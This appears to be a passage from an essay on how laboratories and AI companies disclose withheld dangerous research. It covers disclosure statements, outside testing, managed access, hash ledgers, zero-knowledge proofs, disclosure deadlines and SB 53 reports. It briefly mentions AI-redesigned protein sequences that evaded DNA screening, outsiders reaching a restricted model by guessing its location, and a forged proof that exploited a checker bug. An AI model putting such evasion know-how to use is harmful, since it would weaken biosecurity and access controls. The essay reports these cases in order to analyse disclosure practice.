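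Smyth warned in his preface that secrecy had affected the report's content and emphasis, so readers knew about the gaps, but many still took the published part as a fair sample of the whole. Physics was the safest subject to publish, so the bomb came to look like the work of physicists, although chemists and engineers had done much of it. The historian Alex Wellerstein discusses this "physics-bias" on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2017). Princeton Alumni Weekly goes further and treats the report as a misinformation campaign, but an honest censor who cut only the dangerous parts could have left the same impression.

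A later cut drew attention to what it removed. The first printing mentioned that fission products can "poison" a reactor by absorbing its neutrons, but Princeton University Press left this out of its edition a few weeks later. Soviet translators worked from the Princeton edition but restored the sentence, so they had evidently compared the two and seen which fact the Americans regretted publishing.

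A good statement about withheld research should explain what is missing, why, until when, and what the work does not show. The last part is easy to forget. If the US government had mentioned in December 2011 that no ferret had died after catching bird flu through the air, the false story might never have spread. Anthropic included such a limit in July 2026, when it announced that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, one for digital signatures and one for encryption. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states in its opening summary that the attacks "do not currently affect any production systems", so even people who read only the summary would see the limit.

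But explaining what is being withheld can give the secret away. If American physicists had announced in 1940 that they were withholding a measurement of carbon, German physicists would have had good reason to repeat their own. Readers also have to trust such a statement unless someone else can confirm it.

### Letting an outside body see everything

An outside body can examine the secret material and publish its conclusions without the details. The UK's AI Security Institute did something close to this when it tested Mythos Preview. Such tests make people less likely to dismiss a real danger as publicity or to mistake a company's description for a measurement.

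The body has to be free to speak, as the NSABB was not when the false story about the dead ferrets spread.

It also matters who chooses the testers. Suppose an outsider thinks a model is 50% likely to be dangerous, and competent testers reach the right verdict 90% of the time. If a single tester calls the model dangerous, the outsider should raise the estimate to 90%. But suppose the company secretly hired three testers, whose mistakes are independent, and planned to publish just one "dangerous" verdict if it got any. A harmless model would then get at least one such verdict 27% of the time, so the published verdict would justify raising the estimate only to 79%. A company that wanted to look safe could do the same with reassuring verdicts. Announcing every test before it starts would make this harder, because outsiders would notice missing results.

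### Giving the details to vetted people

In 2011 nobody had a system for giving the full bird flu papers to scientists who needed them, but a paper *Science* published in October 2025 came with a system for sharing its withheld details with scientists who need them.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to catch orders for dangerous genes, such as those for toxins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a team led by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their genetic sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. The team sent the sequences to four developers of screening software. The software missed hundreds of potentially dangerous ones, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). After the developers patched it, each version missed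 only a few percent.

The paper is open to everyone, but the sequences and other sensitive data are not. The team sorted the material into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation based in Geneva. They explain who they are and what they want the data for, and sign an agreement before they receive any.

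This arrangement addresses critics' complaint about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview that the company making the claims also chose who could check them. A sceptic who wants to test the protein result can apply to a third party instead of Microsoft.

Readers could still overrate the danger. The team had worked on computers and hadn't made any of the redesigned toxins, so nobody knew how many would work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with harmless proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* and found that current AI tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. People who are told that AI-designed toxins can evade screening should also be told about this result.

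Managed access also fails if the wrong people get in. Just over two weeks after Anthropic announced its restricted model Mythos, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that outsiders had reached it by guessing where it was located. Anthropic could cut intruders off because the model ran on computers it controlled, but nobody can take back a leaked file of protein sequences.

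People with access may also be unable to share what they learn. Project Glasswing's partners initially asked for confidentiality agreements. Anthropic later changed the agreements so that partners could share important findings more widely, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

### Sealing a claim with a hash

A laboratory can also show that it had a secret at a certain time, without revealing it, by publishing a hash of the secret, the kind of code that Anthropic used for unpatched flaws. One common hash function turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

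A tipster who wants to prove after a horse race that she had picked the winner can publish the hash of a sentence naming her horse before the race, then reveal the sentence afterwards. Anyone can hash the sentence and check that the two hashes match, which shows that she didn't change her pick. She needs to add random characters to the sentence before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could try the names of all eight horses and find the match. She could also cheat by publishing eight hashes, one for each horse, and revealing only the winning sentence, which her audience could detect only by counting the hashes whose sentences she never reveals.

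When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of reports and exploits for unpatched flaws. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Outsiders could then check that Anthropic had found these flaws before it made its claims. But Carlini and colleagues admitted in a footnote that the hashes did not prove anything about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Even 15 genuine documents would not be enough to support a claim of thousands of serious flaws.

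Anthropic later started a much larger public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Each is the hash of a document that records the flaw, where it is, how to reproduce it and how serious Claude thought it was. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains when readers learn more:

- Before Anthropic tells the maintainers, they see only the hash and a date.
- After it sends the report, they also see the severity ratings.
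- When the disclosure period ends, they see the name of the software and the type of flaw, and can download the document to check it against the hash.

Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, and it marks the entries it withdraws. Readers can therefore count the hashes whose contents haven't been revealed, as the tipster's audience would need to.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that a date may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Proving that an entry existed on a given day requires a copy of the ledger saved by someone else. The number of entries is also an unreliable count of flaws. Three of the dashboard's totals fell in November, mainly because Anthropic had found that many reported flaws were duplicates.

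A sealed claim is of little use if it is never revealed. About three weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that Anthropic had left ten entries unrevealed past its 90-day deadline. Another 168 would reach the deadline within a month. The ledger also lacked the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had advertised in April, though the company's dashboard included it by November.

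### Proving a result without revealing it

A hash can show that a file exists, but not that the method described in it works. A zero-knowledge proof can convince people that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

For example, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend wants to prove that they differ without telling him which is red. He hides the balls behind his back, switches them or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he switched them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so if she does get 20 right, he can be confident that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which is red.

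Google researchers published a more elaborate proof of this kind in March 2026. It concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic but could be broken by a large enough quantum computer. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could find a key in about nine minutes if it had done some of the computation in advance. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits needed were nearly 20 times higher. Google's best processor had 105, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

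The researchers published their estimate but withheld their circuits, the sequences of operations that the quantum computer would run. They published because people who think an attack is further off than it is may delay replacing vulnerable cryptography. But they worried that an estimate without evidence could damage currencies that depend on public confidence, so they proved that their circuits existed and pointed out what quantum computers did not threaten, such as the system Bitcoin uses to add new blocks of transactions. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other teams to do the same.

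To make the proof, the researchers fed a secret circuit into a public program, which ran it on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer and counted the operations and qubits used. The proof shows, without revealing the circuit, that the program ran correctly and reported certain totals. The program generated the inputs from the circuit itself, so the researchers couldn't simply choose easy ones. A circuit that was wrong 0.1% of the time would pass all 9,024 tests only about once in 8,000 attempts.

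The proof covers only one step of the attack, the addition of points on an elliptic curve, which accounts for most of the computation. The headline figures of 500,000 qubits and nine minutes also depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the program couldn't check.

#### The forged proof

On 17 April the security firm Trail of Bits published a false proof that Google's software accepted. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that Google's program identified each operation by a number, and that certain numbers outside the normal range made it carry out a resource-intensive operation without counting it. The circuit in the false proof therefore appeared to use none of these operations, while Google's circuits needed at least 2.1 million.

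The bugs did not affect Google's scientific results, and Google fixed them. But the forgery showed that anyone relying on the proof still had to trust the programmers who wrote the checker, even if they no longer had to trust the quantum researchers. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the checker and its instructions.

#### How long the secret lasted

André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, matched the withheld circuits in about two months. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Craig Gidney (2026) congratulated him on doing it first and on slightly reducing the number of resource-intensive operations. Gidney had worked on the Google paper and hadn't expected the secret to last the year. Four months before that paper, his team had published a more efficient way to multiply for a different algorithm. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and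 saw how to apply the idea. To protect the circuits, Google would have had to keep the multiplication method secret too.

Gidney thought such proofs would usually fail. A dramatic announcement can bring many more people into a small field, and the Google paper had already prompted a public challenge to improve on its circuits. Rivals also find a problem easier once they know it has a solution. And if quantum computers that can break codes already existed, criminals could learn from a proof whom to threaten for the method. He concluded that researchers should "just publish openly".

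One quick success doesn't show how much the announcement helped, since Schrottenloher might have found the same circuits without it. But a zero-knowledge proof is unusually convincing evidence that something is possible, so it suits cases where rivals already know that and lack only the details.

#### What silence would have meant

Google's researchers could have published nothing, but some people would have taken that as a warning too. A few months earlier, the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson had predicted in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that people who estimate what it would take to break real codes would eventually stop publishing. "For all we know," he added, "that point may have been passed already." He called this the clearest warning he could give in public. He compared the situation with March 1940, when Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch estimated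 how much uranium a bomb needed and sent the result through military channels instead of to a journal.

After that post, a long gap between estimates could have looked ominous even if researchers had made no progress. One of Aaronson's readers also doubted that secrecy would achieve much, because anyone able to build such a computer could presumably work out how to use it.

### Rules that treat every case alike

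If researchers always wait up to 90 days before publishing a flaw, nobody can tell from their silence on day 40 whether the flaw is serious. Computer security has the best-established form of this pooling. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public after a fix or a deadline. In 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted its "90 + 30" rule, which gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch.

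Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would publish a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice would name the product and its maker and give the date the 90-day deadline expired, but no details of the flaw. Outsiders could see that details were being withheld. Every flaw got the same kind of notice, so the notices didn't show which flaws were most dangerous.

AI is making long waits harder to justify. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days can create "a false sense of secrecy". Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that Project Zero now publishes the details after 90 days even if nobody has fixed the flaw. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*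 that the limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

Anthropic is similarly cutting its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with those it reports in January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that one reason is that AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw.

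Maintainers may not be able to meet a 30-day deadline, since by November they had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Researchers who keep to the deadline may publish flaws that nobody has repaired, but making exceptions gives attackers information. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows an extra 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress, and longer for unusually complex repairs. When most flaws are published on time, attackers can guess that an overdue one is hard to fix.

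#### Reviewing every paper in a field

Breit's committee applied the same principle to fission papers in 1940, and American cryptographers tried a voluntary version in the early 1980s. A secrecy order against one invention marks it as important. The US government imposed such an order in 1978 on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after public protest.

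The National Security Agency then asked for talks with academics, and the American Council on Education set up a study group. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send their cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

If every author had taken part, outsiders could have learned nothing from a paper's submission to the NSA. But authors were free to skip the review, and foreign researchers had little reason to join. Even a review of every paper hides which ones are sensitive only until reviewers ask an author to hold back a result, because the author can tell colleagues about the request.

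### Reports that the law requires

A company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including models they never release. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

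Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

Regular reports share one advantage of pooling. If a company sends a summary every quarter, the arrival of one isn't a sign of bad news, whereas a special announcement about a single model attracts attention.

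SB 53 also lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. They don't have to say when readers will see the removed material, which a good statement about withheld research should also include.

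The public learns little from the confidential reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state will publish only anonymized yearly summaries of the incidents and of what employees report under SB 53's whistleblower protections. Officials can therefore learn about a hidden model from the reports while the public remains mistaken about it. Officials also have to rely largely on each company's own assessment, because SB 53 doesn't require outside testing.

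### Pooling or openness?

| Practice | Mistake it helps prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of what is missing | assuming the worst about the missing part | readers must trust it, and it may contain a hint |
| Outside checking | dismissing a real danger or accepting an exaggerated one | the company may choose the checker or limit what it can publish |
| Managed access | assuming that no independent expert can test the claim | leaks |
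| Hash commitment | suspecting that someone invented the evidence later | proves nothing about the contents until someone opens it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | doubting that a secret result is real | tells rivals that the result is possible |
| Routine deadlines and reviews | reading danger into a single silence | delays harmless work, and exceptions stand out |
| Required reports | assuming that a model is safe because nobody outside has heard of it | the public sees little of them |

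Laboratories can't fully combine openness with pooling, which means treating every paper alike. A laboratory that explains why it is withholding one paper sets that paper apart from the others. But if it gives no explanation for any paper, outsiders can't tell whether it is taking a precaution or covering something up.

Pooling also delays harmless papers. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year, of which 10 are dangerous. If reviewers hold every paper for two weeks, the delays to the 990 harmless papers add up to about 38 years.

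The better choice depends partly on what rivals already know. In 1940 few physicists had realised that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, so even a careful explanation of why Turner's paper was late might have led them to the idea. By April 2026 the leading AI companies all knew that models could find software flaws, so Anthropic revealed less by explaining what worried it.

Researchers can reduce the conflict by publishing their rule for withholding details and their totals while keeping individual cases secret. Project Zero's notices and Anthropic's ledger do some of this, so outsiders can see whether either organisation starts withholding more than usual or stops meeting its deadlines. But this works best when there are many cases. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, so one more entry reveals very little.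 An AI company may withhold only one or two models a year, and with so few, following a routine rule would not hide which one it considers dangerous.
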